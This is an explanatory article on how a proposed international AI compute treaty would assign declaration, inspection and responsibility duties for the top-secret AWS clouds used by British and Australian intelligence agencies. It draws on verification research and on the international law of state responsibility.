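# Allied intelligence agencies on American top-secret clouds: which state answers for the AI under a treaty

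## What is a top-secret cloud, and what would an AI treaty ask of it?

In cloud computing, customers rent computers in a company's data centres and use them over a network. A few companies, known as hyperscalers, run such data centres around the world. They include the American companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Their customers include intelligence agencies, which need a top-secret cloud for their most sensitive work. A top-secret cloud is cut off from public networks and approved for a government's most highly classified data. British and Australian agencies have contracted with AWS for such clouds, on which they can also run AI.

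Researchers and some governments are discussing international agreements that would limit the most powerful AI by limiting the computing power it depends on. A top-secret cloud that one state uses and a foreign company runs would be hard to cover under such an agreement, because several states have some claim to authority over the same machines and each could argue that the duties belong to another.

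### How a classified cloud differs from a public one

In a public cloud, many customers share the same buildings and often the same machines, and software keeps their data apart. Customers connect over the internet, and the provider's engineers can do much of their work remotely. Providers group their data centres into "regions", each serving one area.

A top-secret cloud runs much the same software as a public cloud, but in a separate place. AWS built its first for the American intelligence agencies, under a 2013 contract worth a reported $600 million. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017), the company essentially copied its public platform into a highly secured site for those agencies alone. The site opened in 2014, and AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. "Air-gapped" means the cloud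 has no connection to the internet. A second top-secret region followed in 2021. According to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021), AWS would say only that it was more than 1,000 miles from the first, which is in northern Virginia. Such secrecy is usual for an intelligence facility, but a treaty declaration would normally start with the facility's address.

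The company's engineers can monitor, update and switch off machines in a public region remotely, but in an air-gapped region they have to be on the site or on the closed network, and new software has to come in through a controlled transfer. This work requires a security clearance, so the government that grants clearances has a say in which of the company's employees may work on the machines. It would also have a say in whether a foreign inspector could have access to them.

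Encryption adds a further barrier by scrambling data so that only the holder of a key can read it. If the agency keeps the keys itself, a technician who removes a disk cannot read what is on it. But a chip generally has to work on unscrambled data, unless it has special features that shield the data during processing. A company that cannot read the files can also still count the chips, measure the electricity they draw and cut off their power. It may know fairly exactly how much computing its customer does but almost nothing about what the computing is for. Arrangements for staff and keys differ from contract to contract, and governments publish little about them.

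### Why proposed agreements count chips and training runs

A limit on AI must apply to something outsiders can measure. A finished model is a file, which anyone who has it can copy in secret. Making a leading model is much harder to hide, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings with a large power supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to check compliance, therefore covers only "large-scale" computing, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Rules set at that level would not apply to universities and small firms.

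Two quantities matter most. One is the stock of chips, which analysts often express in H100-equivalents: units of capacity equal to one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The other is the size of a training run, the process that produces a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The two are connected by simple multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

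An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their peak, they perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at 100%, the total could not exceed about 8 × 10^25. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can therefore calculate the maximum compute used in the run without seeing any of the data or code, which is a considerable advantage at a secret facility.

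The count is an imperfect measure of danger. Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified limit on operations needs a separate analysis to show that it addresses the risk that worries governments. What is counted also matters a good deal for intelligence agencies, because an agency may train no large model of its own and simply run existing ones, day and night, over intercepted messages or satellite images. A duty to declare chips would cover that agency's cloud if it were big enough, but a duty to declare training runs would not.

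### The duties to declare, to admit inspectors and to answer for a breach

A declaration is a formal report that a treaty requires of a state, listing its facilities, equipment or activities. Baker and colleagues call a use of computing "declared" if the party has reported it, and checking it means establishing that the models and outputs were produced as the party says and have the properties the rules require. Inspectors would also have to check that nothing is missing, by accounting for the use of every known AI data centre and looking for hidden ones. A top-secret cloud could make both tasks harder, since a state might acknowledge the building but refuse to discuss the workloads (the computing jobs that run in it), or might leave the building off the list.

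Admitting inspectors need not mean letting a foreign official walk the aisles. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips that log what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that record physical quantities such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the intelligence that states already gather on one another

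The methods that rely on people could start soonest. The hardware methods still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until that research is done. Both kinds of method are harder to use in a top-secret cloud. A device that copies traffic between chips is close to what the air gap is meant to keep out, even if both sides have vetted it carefully. A whistleblower in an intelligence service could face prosecution unless the state wrote an exception into its secrecy laws. Power sensors look easier to accept because they reveal how much work the chips do but little about its content, although an agency might consider even its busy hours secret.

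The remaining duty is to answer for a breach, which means the state must accept the violation as its own, stop it and make good the harm. A breach need not involve a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate with verification a violation in its own right, and that other parties could presume a refusal was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. One state could therefore be in breach for refusing access while a different state was in breach for the activity that access would have revealed.

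### One cloud and three states

An invented case shows how the treaty's duties can fall on different states. The foreign intelligence service of Arvia rents a top-secret cloud. The data centre is in Belmark, an ally, and the company that runs it has its headquarters in Corland. All three states have joined a treaty that requires parties to declare any site with more than 5,000 H100-equivalents and forbids them to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The site holds 10,000 H100s. Arvia's service trains a model on them for 90 days at 40% of their peak performance, which uses three times the FLOP limit by the arithmetic above.

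Arvia is the user state, whose agency decides what to run. Belmark is the host state, where the data centre stands. Corland is the operator's home state, where the company or its parent is based.

If the treaty says only that each party shall declare "its" AI computing, Belmark can say that the chips serve Arvia, Arvia that they belong to a company from Corland, and Corland that they are in Belmark. No state would then declare the site. If all three were scrupulous, each might declare it, and the world total would count it three times. Dividing the declaration among them is also difficult, because each party knows different facts. Belmark knows about the building and its power supply, the company knows the number of chips, and Arvia may be the only party that knows about the training run.

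Real cases are often simpler than this one. When an agency keeps its cloud in its own country, that country is both the user state and the host state, and only the company is foreign.

### Jurisdiction, control and attribution

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a place, person or company. Two of the principles it can be based on matter here. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, take both definitions from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard summary of the law, and apply them to data centres. In the example, Belmark's claim is based on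 territory and Corland's on the company's nationality. If the company works in Belmark through a local subsidiary, Corland may have to act through the parent company, since a subsidiary usually has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. Arvia has authority over its own agency and officials.

Overlaps of this kind are common. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found American operators in 18% of them. Weighted by investment, the American share was 48%, and among projects with reported AI uses it was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value. These figures are rough because they come from public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 and use money as a stand-in for computing capacity, and because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. The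 figures also don't measure secret facilities directly. Still, they show that when a state has data centres built on its territory, another government often has legal authority over the company that operates them.

A legal hold is not the same as control, which is the practical power to direct, inspect or stop an activity, whatever the legal title. Richardson and colleagues observe that a claim of jurisdiction gives a government actual control only if it can enforce the claim, if the company cooperates and if existing international agreements allow it. Corland may order the company to shut the cloud down, but the order has to reach technicians who live in Belmark and hold Arvian clearances. In the example the powers would probably divide like this:

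| State | Basis of jurisdiction | What it can do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia (user state) | Authority over its own agency | Start, stop or describe the workload |
| Belmark (host state) | Territory | Enter the site or cut its power |
| Corland (operator's home state) | Nationality of the company | Order the company to report, or to withdraw staff and support |

Attribution is a separate legal step that treats an act as the act of a particular state, so it decides which state breached the treaty by carrying out a forbidden training run. Arvia's agency ordered the run, so on the ordinary view it is Arvia's act, even though the machines were in Belmark and the company's employees kept them running. Belmark might still have broken a duty of its own, for instance by failing to declare the site.

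### Treaties in force in December 2026

No treaty known to be in force in early December 2026 requires states to declare AI computing. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). It does not create an inventory of chips, and under Article 3 parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

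The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one ratification, by the European Union. Even if four more had arrived the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027. Britain and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Australia is not on the list.

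On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a newer agreement in Shanghai that founds a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives its purpose as international cooperation and the healthy, orderly development of AI, and mentions no duty to declare anything.

Washington and Beijing have so far relied on talks and understandings. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military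 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government had explained how this would work by 28 November, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The AI safety pact that President Trump unveiled in September is voluntary and binds no state, since the other signatories are companies (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

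## What did Britain and Australia buy from Amazon?

Britain and Australia both hired AWS to provide top-secret clouds for their intelligence agencies, but Australia has disclosed much more about its contract. Its prime minister announced the contract in a press release that gave the price and listed the purposes. British officials refused to discuss theirs, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper.

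### The British contract of 2021

On 25 October 2021, the Financial Times reported that Britain's three intelligence agencies had hired AWS to host classified material. The Irish Times ran the full text as *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material*. Four people familiar with the discussions said the agreement dated from that year, and nobody involved had meant the details to become public.

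According to the report, GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, had championed the purchase. MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, would also use the cloud, as would other departments such as the Ministry of Defence during joint operations. The often-quoted price of £500 million to £1 billion over ten years is an outside estimate by industry experts.

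The agencies spent £4.87 billion from their shared budget in 2023/24, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), so a cloud costing £50 million to £100 million a year would take about 1% to 2% of that. The published accounts give only combined totals, so a contract of that size would not stand out in them.

The Financial Times's sources described fairly ordinary uses of AI. Speech recognition would pick out and translate particular voices from hours of intercepted recordings, officers overseas would be able to share data more easily, and each agency could search the others' databases faster. Ciaran Martin, who ran the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of GCHQ, until 2020, said the agencies would get answers from huge amounts of data in minutes instead of weeks or months, but denied that the purpose was to collect more data. These tasks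 all involve running AI models over data the agencies already hold, and none requires training a very large model. If the sources' description is right, a duty to declare only large training runs might never apply to the British cloud.

The same sources said that all the data would stay in Britain and that Amazon would have no access to the information on the platform. Neither statement establishes who owns the site or maintains the machines. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that the data would be in Amazon data centres, but it gave no separate source for this, and the Financial Times had said only that the data would be in Britain. Data Center Dynamics also pointed out that Amazon might learn something from patterns of use even if it could not read the data.

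GCHQ told the Financial Times that it would not discuss its business relationships with technology suppliers, and AWS declined to comment. Reuters got no further information from either. FedScoop's *AWS inks cloud contract with UK spy agencies* described a single-vendor contract worth up to $1.4 billion, roughly the top of the British estimate in dollars. Tidman (2021), in *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host classified material*, added earlier remarks by GCHQ about AI. All of these reports rely on the Financial Times for the contract itself, so they don't independently confirm it.

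### What is on the official record in Britain

The best official evidence comes from the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, a group of nine MPs and peers who can see classified material. It opened an inquiry into "Cloud Technologies" in May 2021, five months before the newspaper story. The inquiry lasted more than four and a half years. There was no committee from May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for an election, until December. The members also complained of a severe staff shortage.

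Prime Minister Keir Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, told Parliament in March that the committee had delivered a closed report on cloud technologies on 5 January and that the government had sent a closed response on 6 March. The committee usually publishes its reports with the secret passages blacked out, so readers can at least see where something is missing, but no text of this report is public. Starmer's statement does not mention Amazon.

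The committee's annual report is more useful, because it lists the agencies' major projects. All three were preparing to move to a cloud platform in 2022/23:

| Agency | What the committee reported |
|---|---|
| MI5 | Still building the platform and moving data to it in 2022/23; outline business case approved in May 2024 |
| MI6 | Hired commercial partners and chose five systems to move first; delays cost an estimated £16.9 million in 2022/23 |
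| GCHQ | Completed five project milestones in 2022/23 |

The agencies and dates in these entries fit the AWS contract, but none of the entries names the supplier, so the match is an inference. The entries also suggest that the agencies adopted the cloud slowly. An outline business case normally comes before the final approval of a British government project, so MI5 was probably still some way from full use three years after the reported signing. The list of major projects for 2023/24 has no cloud entry for MI6 or GCHQ, which may have finished the work or reported it under another heading.

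According to Tidman, GCHQ said in February 2021 that it had fully embraced AI to find patterns in global data, and its director at the time, Jeremy Fleming, wrote that AI would be at the heart of its future ability to protect the country. The Intelligence and Security Committee later reported that a research programme run across the agencies had given expertise and money to the government's AI Taskforce, partly to speed up the adoption of AI in national security work. These accounts show the agencies' ambitions for AI, but not which models run on the top-secret cloud or how many chips it has.

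### The argument about sovereignty in Britain

The purchase surprised some security experts. One veteran told the Financial Times that "sovereignty matters" and that Britain had always built and maintained its security technology in-house. Gus Hosein, who runs the campaign group Privacy International, objected to the secrecy and said there was much that Parliament, regulators and the public needed to know. He also thought Amazon should have to say which countries' security services it was willing to work for.

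Martin answered that the agencies could manage the risk. He accepted that restricting the supplier's access to data was extremely important, but said there were ways to do it if the company came from a reliable country and the agencies understood its technology. GCHQ had looked for a British supplier first, but two people familiar with the deal said no domestic company could offer the scale or capabilities it needed.

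Ardi Janjeva and James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, largely agreed with Martin. In *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, they called the immediate worry about data sovereignty slightly misleading, since the data would most likely stay on British soil and the cloud would probably be air-gapped. They thought a home-grown system would have cost far more than the Amazon contract and carried more risk. American technology companies had been taking on a larger role in British intelligence for two decades, and Janjeva and Sullivan saw the contract as a continuation of that trend.

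They were less comfortable with relying on one supplier, which was "suboptimal to say the least". The agencies might find it hard to leave if they built tools that worked only on that supplier's cloud. A private company also answers to shareholders, whose interests may differ from the agencies' and may change. Sullivan was also concerned about privacy and, in comments summarised in RUSI's *Cybersecurity experts warn on UK spy deal with Amazon* (2021), asked whether oversight would keep up with agencies that could suddenly search personal data on a much larger scale.

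The two sides were partly talking about different things. Keeping the data in Britain and out of the supplier's sight protects secrets, but it does much less to help a government keep the system running after a quarrel with the supplier or the supplier's own government. An AI treaty would raise similar questions about control, because inspectors would care much more about who can count the chips and stop the machines than about who can read the files.

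France was trying a different arrangement at the time. Data Center Dynamics described a plan by two French companies, Capgemini and Orange, to set up a firm called Bleu that would offer Microsoft's cloud services from data centres in France. Bleu's own staff would run the sites, which would be separate from the rest of Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft would only supply the technology. A similar scheme in Germany, in which Deutsche Telekom managed Microsoft's customers from 2015, had failed. Britain therefore had other models to consider, but none was very encouraging. Bleu was also meant for sensitive public-sector data in general, not for an intelligence service's top-secret files.

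### The Australian contract of 2024

On 4 July 2024, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Richard Marles, his deputy and defence minister, announced Australia's contract in *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. The government would invest at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) over ten years. The contracting agency is the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's counterpart to GCHQ. All ten agencies of Australia's intelligence community and the defence forces will use the cloud, according to the National Intelligence Community's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* (2024). The Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates the ten agencies, sponsors the programme.

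The ministers left the physical details out of their release, but the press reported some of them. Greene (2024), in *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence*, reported that there would be three data centres in secret locations, that a local subsidiary of AWS would run the cloud, and that the government planned to have it working by 2027. iTnews' *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud* reported that AWS would both build and run the infrastructure. The ministers said AWS would engage Australian businesses to help design and build it, but did not specify what those businesses would do.

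It is unclear whether the A$2 billion includes operating costs. Marles said the money was "to establish and operate" the cloud. But Greene reported that operating costs would add billions more in the coming years, and Tech Monitor called the A$2 billion an initial cost and said later running costs were still undetermined. The words "at least" in the announcement are consistent with both readings.

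ASD's director-general, Rachel Noble, called the cloud a vital part of REDSPICE, a programme to expand the agency's intelligence and cyber capabilities. Breaking Defense's *$2 billion AUD deal for top secret Aussie cloud with AWS* (2024) noted that the previous government had already announced REDSPICE in March 2022. The outlet presumed that AWS's existing work for the CIA had helped it win the contract. The ministers cited the company's experience with classified clouds and its long presence in Australia.

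The Australian government names AI as a purpose of its cloud, whereas in Britain only the press has linked AI to the contract. The ministers said the cloud would give agencies opportunities to use AI and machine learning on the country's most classified data. Noble told reporters that ASD would use more AI to analyse data, according to Reuters' *Australia spy agency moves intelligence data to cloud in Amazon deal* (2024). Pressed on what this meant day to day, Noble said only in general terms that AI would help the agency make sense of what it collects, pick out what matters to the national interest and write intelligence reports much as the agency had for 80 years. As in Britain, this sounds like running models rather than training large ones. AWS said customers could choose among its services, including computing, storage, databases, analytics and AI. It did not list the AI models on offer,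 and agencies might bring in their own or another company's.

### "Sovereign" and "interoperable"

Australian ministers described the cloud as sovereign and said in the same announcement that it would support greater interoperability and deeper collaboration with the United States. Greene reported that the government insisted Australia would have complete sovereignty over it, but the published announcement does not define the word. Andrew Shearer, the director-general of national intelligence, had first revealed the project in a 2023 speech to an American audience.

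The two promises can be consistent. Interoperability means that systems can exchange data and run the same tools, and Australia could use the same software as its allies while deciding for itself what to share. Complete sovereignty is harder to reconcile with dependence on a foreign supplier for new software, spare parts and specialist knowledge. Joseph Brookes, in *Australia's Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty*, reported in 2025 that some experts disputed the claim of a fully sovereign system. Critics also asked why the government had chosen a single American company over local providers. The government's calling the system "sovereign" does not settle whether American law could reach AWS's machines in Australia.

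Iain Rouse, who ran AWS's public-sector business in Australia and New Zealand, said the company would keep adapting the system with the government for years rather than just deliver a fixed set of requirements. That is normal for a cloud, since customers are largely paying for constant updates. It also means that Australia isn't buying a finished system that it could keep running unchanged if AWS left.

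### Progress up to December 2026

The Australian cloud was still under development in mid-2025. Brookes wrote that the launch was planned for 2027, but that some experts doubted AWS and the government could meet that date. Some also doubted that Australia had enough people with the right security clearance to build and operate it. A shortage of cleared staff would also be a problem for a treaty, because the same small group would have to run the cloud and escort any inspectors.

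ASD signed another contract with AWS at about that time, which is easy to confuse with the top-secret one. iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract* describes a three-year deal for public cloud services, under an agreement open to the whole federal government. It was worth about eleven times as much as ASD's previous 13 AWS contracts combined. ASD would not comment on the specifics. The contract shows that an intelligence agency can have substantial computing outside its top-secret cloud, on machines it shares with ordinary customers. A declaration that covered only the secret sites could therefore miss part of what the agency uses.

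There is little evidence from 2026. In August the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described Australia as a leader from which Japan could learn. Japan's defence ministry was reportedly preparing to move classified information to clouds run by American companies from its 2027 fiscal year. *Building What Matters* (2026), a recruitment article that AWS paid for in Australian Defence Magazine in September, sought staff to run its Australian cloud infrastructure and open new regions on time. This is consistent with AWS still building the top-secret cloud, but the hiring may have been for its large public cloud business in Australia. As of early December 2026, there was no known announcement that the top-secret cloud had opened. iTnews' *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia* reported that Australia's part in Project Arcadia, an AI programme of the Five Eyes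 intelligence alliance, was also unclear.

### Would either cloud be big enough to declare?

Neither government has published the number of AI chips in its cloud, and the price is a poor guide. Suppose, for illustration, that each H100-equivalent costs US$40,000, including its share of the server. If Australia spent a tenth of its US$1.3 billion on AI chips, it could buy 3,250 of them. If it spent a quarter, it could buy 8,125. A treaty with a threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents would cover only the larger purchase, but the public budget would look the same in both cases. Estimates for the British contract are similar in size and leave the same doubt. Whether a treaty covered Australia's cloud could also depend on whether it counted the chips at the three sites separately or together.

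### Who holds what

Public evidence indicates that British agencies use a cloud in Britain and that Australian agencies will use one in Australia. In both cases the user state is also the host state, so the only other state involved is the United States, the operator's home state. Britain remains the host state even when its officers connect from abroad, because the machines stay in Britain.

It should therefore be fairly easy to say which government ought to declare the building. The difficulty is in how the American company and the local government divide up the machines, the staff and the keys, and on that point the record is poor. The tables below separate what officials and AWS have stated from what only the press has reported. For Britain, nothing in the table comes from an official statement:

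| Britain | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land | In Britain; owner not public | Press report |
| Buildings | Amazon's, according to one trade publication; not confirmed | Press report |
| Chips | Owner and number not public | None |
| Staff | Employer not public | None |
| Encryption keys | Holder not public; Amazon reportedly has no access to the data | Press report |
| AI models | Supplier not public | None |
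| Workloads | Presumably chosen by GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, and by the Ministry of Defence in joint operations | Inference from the reported users |

For Australia, officials have confirmed the country, the company and the users, and the press has added the number of sites and the local subsidiary:

| Australia | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Three secret sites in Australia; owner not public | Official statement for the country, press report for the sites |
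| Buildings | AWS is to build them with Australian businesses; owner not public | Official statement |
| Chips | Owner and number not public | None |
| Staff | A local AWS subsidiary is to run the cloud; any government share of the staff is not public | Press report |
| Encryption keys | Holder not public | None |
| AI models | AWS is to offer AI services; the models and any other suppliers are not public | Company statement |
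| Workloads | Presumably chosen by the ten intelligence agencies and the defence forces | Inference from the official list of users |

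## Whose conduct is it under the law of state responsibility?

Treaties usually set out what states must do and leave general international law to settle when a person's act counts as the act of a state. The standard guide to that law is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published with a detailed commentary. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly merely took note of them in December 2001, but courts still rely on them heavily. In its judgment on the 1995 Srebrenica massacres, the International Court of Justice (2007), which decides disputes between states, treated Articles 4 and 8 as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. It left open whether the other articles on attribution have the same status.

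In the earlier example, Arvia's foreign intelligence service carried out a forbidden training run in Belmark, in a data centre that a Corland company runs.

### An act and an obligation

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The obligation must be in force for that state at the time. If Arvia had stayed out of the treaty, the training run would still be Arvia's act, but it would not have breached a treaty obligation.

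Other states do not generally have to show that the breach caused damage. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that requires each party to pass a certain law. A party that fails to pass it is in breach, even if nobody can show a loss. A duty to declare chips would probably work the same way, so nobody would need to prove that an undeclared site had made the world more dangerous. Other states do not have to show intent either, unless the treaty makes it part of the rule. If Arvia's service went over the limit because it miscalculated, Arvia would still be in breach.

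Article 3 matters for secret facilities because it prevents a state from using its own law as an excuse. The commission cites the case of the steamship *Wimbledon*, which Germany refused passage through the Kiel Canal. Germany relied on its neutrality orders, but the court held that the Treaty of Versailles prevailed and required Germany to let the ship through. Similarly, a state that had promised to declare its AI data centres could not plead an official secrets act. It would have to negotiate any exemption for intelligence facilities into the treaty.

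### The agency that orders the run

Under Article 4, the basic rule of attribution, the conduct of any organ of a state is an act of that state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Britain's GCHQ and Australia's ASD are government agencies, so they clearly qualify as organs. A government could not escape the rule by giving such an agency its own legal personality or by denying in domestic law that it is an organ.

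The agency's conduct is still the state's even though the agency rents its computers from a business. According to the commentary, an organ's conduct, including signing a contract, is the state's even when lawyers would classify it as commercial. But breaching a contract does not by itself violate international law. If Arvia's service failed to pay its cloud bill, the company might have a claim only in an ordinary court.

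Under Article 7, a state answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. In most cases, then, a government can't avoid responsibility by saying that its officers acted without permission. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that Mexico gave them. Arvia would therefore also be responsible if one of its intelligence officers used an official account to start the training run against orders. It might even struggle to disown an officer who trained the model for private profit, because the officers in the Caire case were also after money.

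If Arvia's service ordered the run, Article 4 alone makes it Arvia's act, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. If GCHQ or ASD ordered a similar run on its AWS cloud, the act would be Britain's or Australia's.

### When does a contractor act for the state?

Arvia's service might deny that it ordered the run and blame the company's engineers. Their legal position would then become important.

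Article 5 covers bodies outside the state, including private companies, that exercise governmental authority under its law. The commission mentions airlines that carry out some immigration checks and security firms that guard prisons. Only the public part of their work counts as the state's conduct. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock.

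Most of what a cloud company does for an intelligence agency, such as keeping servers running, is commercial activity, like a railway company's purchase of rolling stock, even if the customer's work is highly sensitive. The commentary leaves some room to argue that intelligence is a core function of the state and that a contractor inside a top-secret site is part of it, because what counts as "governmental" depends partly on a society's history and traditions. But the state's law must specifically authorise the company to exercise public authority, and the commission calls this a narrow category. AWS might fall within it if a statute let the company's staff choose targets for interception or decide who could see classified files. Neither Britain nor Australia is known to have given AWS such powers.

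Article 8 is more likely to apply. It attributes private conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled the people who carried it out. Any one of the three is enough, and the conduct need not be governmental. If an Arvian officer told the company's engineers to start the run and they did, their conduct would be attributed to Arvia.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the order is vague. Suppose Arvia's service asks only for a better translation model, and the engineers decide on their own to train one that exceeds the limit. The commission's general view is that a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not take on the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. It would ask whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. In its Tadić judgment (ICTY (1999)), the appeals chamber of the International Criminal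 Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with states. It gave the example of a private detective whom a government hires to protect a foreign diplomat, but who mistreats the diplomat instead. The chamber thought the government would be responsible because it had given the detective the job.

The difference may not help Arvia much. An oversized run that produced the model Arvia had asked for looks incidental to the task, so Arvia could well be responsible for it under either approach. If the engineers had used idle chips to train a model for the company to sell, they would have gone well outside the task, and Arvia's responsibility would depend on how much control it had over them.

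### Effective control and overall control

The strict test of control comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court rejected Nicaragua's argument that this support made the United States responsible for everything the contras did. It held that the contras' violations of humanitarian law would be American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations occurred.

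The court reached a different result for a smaller group of Latin American operatives paid by the United States. They had attacked Nicaraguan ports and oil installations on the instructions of American military or intelligence personnel, and the court attributed those attacks to the United States. A cloud engineer who starts a training job on an intelligence officer's instructions is in much the same position as these operatives, while one who merely works at a site the agency pays for is closer to the contras.

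In Tadić, the tribunal had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, because the answer determined whether the conflict was international. It rejected the Nicaragua test for organised armed groups and required only "overall control". A state had overall control if it financed and equipped a group and also helped to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. The state did not have to order each operation. The tribunal argued that states could otherwise avoid responsibility by pointing to the absence of specific instructions, and it cited several decisions in which courts had not required them.

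The International Court of Justice returned to the strict test in 2007. Serbia had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and given their army substantial support, but Bosnia had not proved that Serbian authorities instructed or effectively controlled the operations in which the Srebrenica massacres took place. The court noted that the tribunal tried individuals and did not need to rule on state responsibility. It also objected to overall control as a general rule, because that test "stretches too far, almost to breaking point" the link between a state and the conduct for which it answers.

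The disagreement makes little difference for a cloud company. The ICTY judges reasoned that an organised group has a chain of command and a set of rules, so its members rarely act alone. The same is true of AWS, but the judges applied the looser test only to military and paramilitary groups. For everyone else, they still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards. A court that followed Tadić strictly would therefore treat a contractor much as the International Court of Justice would.

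An intelligence agency has considerable general power over its cloud supplier. It pays for the site and sets the security rules, and its government clears the staff. Under the strict test, this doesn't make the agency responsible for a particular training run. Someone would have to show that the agency instructed, directed or effectively controlled that run.

The court also treats a body as an organ of a state if its "complete dependence" on the state makes it merely the state's instrument. All the body's official conduct then counts as the state's, with no need to examine each operation. Even the Bosnian Serb army was too independent to qualify. AWS, which has customers all over the world, falls far short of this test. A shell company that an agency set up to run its cloud might meet it.

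Proof would probably be the hardest part, because the strict test requires evidence about the particular operation, and a secret site keeps such evidence from outsiders. In an air-gapped cloud, the agency may hold the only records of who started a job. Inspectors could perhaps infer from the chips and electricity use that a large run had taken place, but still be unable to tell whether an officer had ordered it.

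### Keeping a model that nobody ordered

Suppose the company's engineers did train the model on their own initiative, and Arvia's service finds out and decides to keep the model. Under Article 11, a state can make private conduct its own if it later "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct.

The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The students who took the embassy were not acting for Iran at first, since no state body had told them to seize it. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue and the hostages would remain captive, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The International Court of Justice treated the occupation from that point on as an act of Iran.

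Arvia's case would be less clear. The International Law Commission distinguishes adoption from mere approval and requires it to be clear and unequivocal, although a state can adopt conduct through its actions as well as its words. If Arvia publicly claimed the model as a national achievement and used it, that would be fairly strong evidence of adoption. If its service quietly copied the file, other states might never hear about it, and Arvia could argue that using a model is different from adopting the way someone made it. Iran also endorsed the hostage-taking while it was still going on, whereas a training run may be over before the government learns of it. But the commission sees good reason to give a clear adoption retroactive effect, so adopting the run after it ended would not necessarily protect Arvia.

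A state can also adopt only part of the conduct. Arvia might accept responsibility for running the model from now on but deny responsibility for training it. Whether that helped Arvia would depend on whether the treaty restricted using such models as well as training them.

### The company's home state

International law does not treat an American company's conduct as that of the United States merely because the company is American. The commission explained that a state could, in theory, answer for everyone connected to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, but that the law rejects this approach to confine responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and to respect the independence of people who act on their own account.

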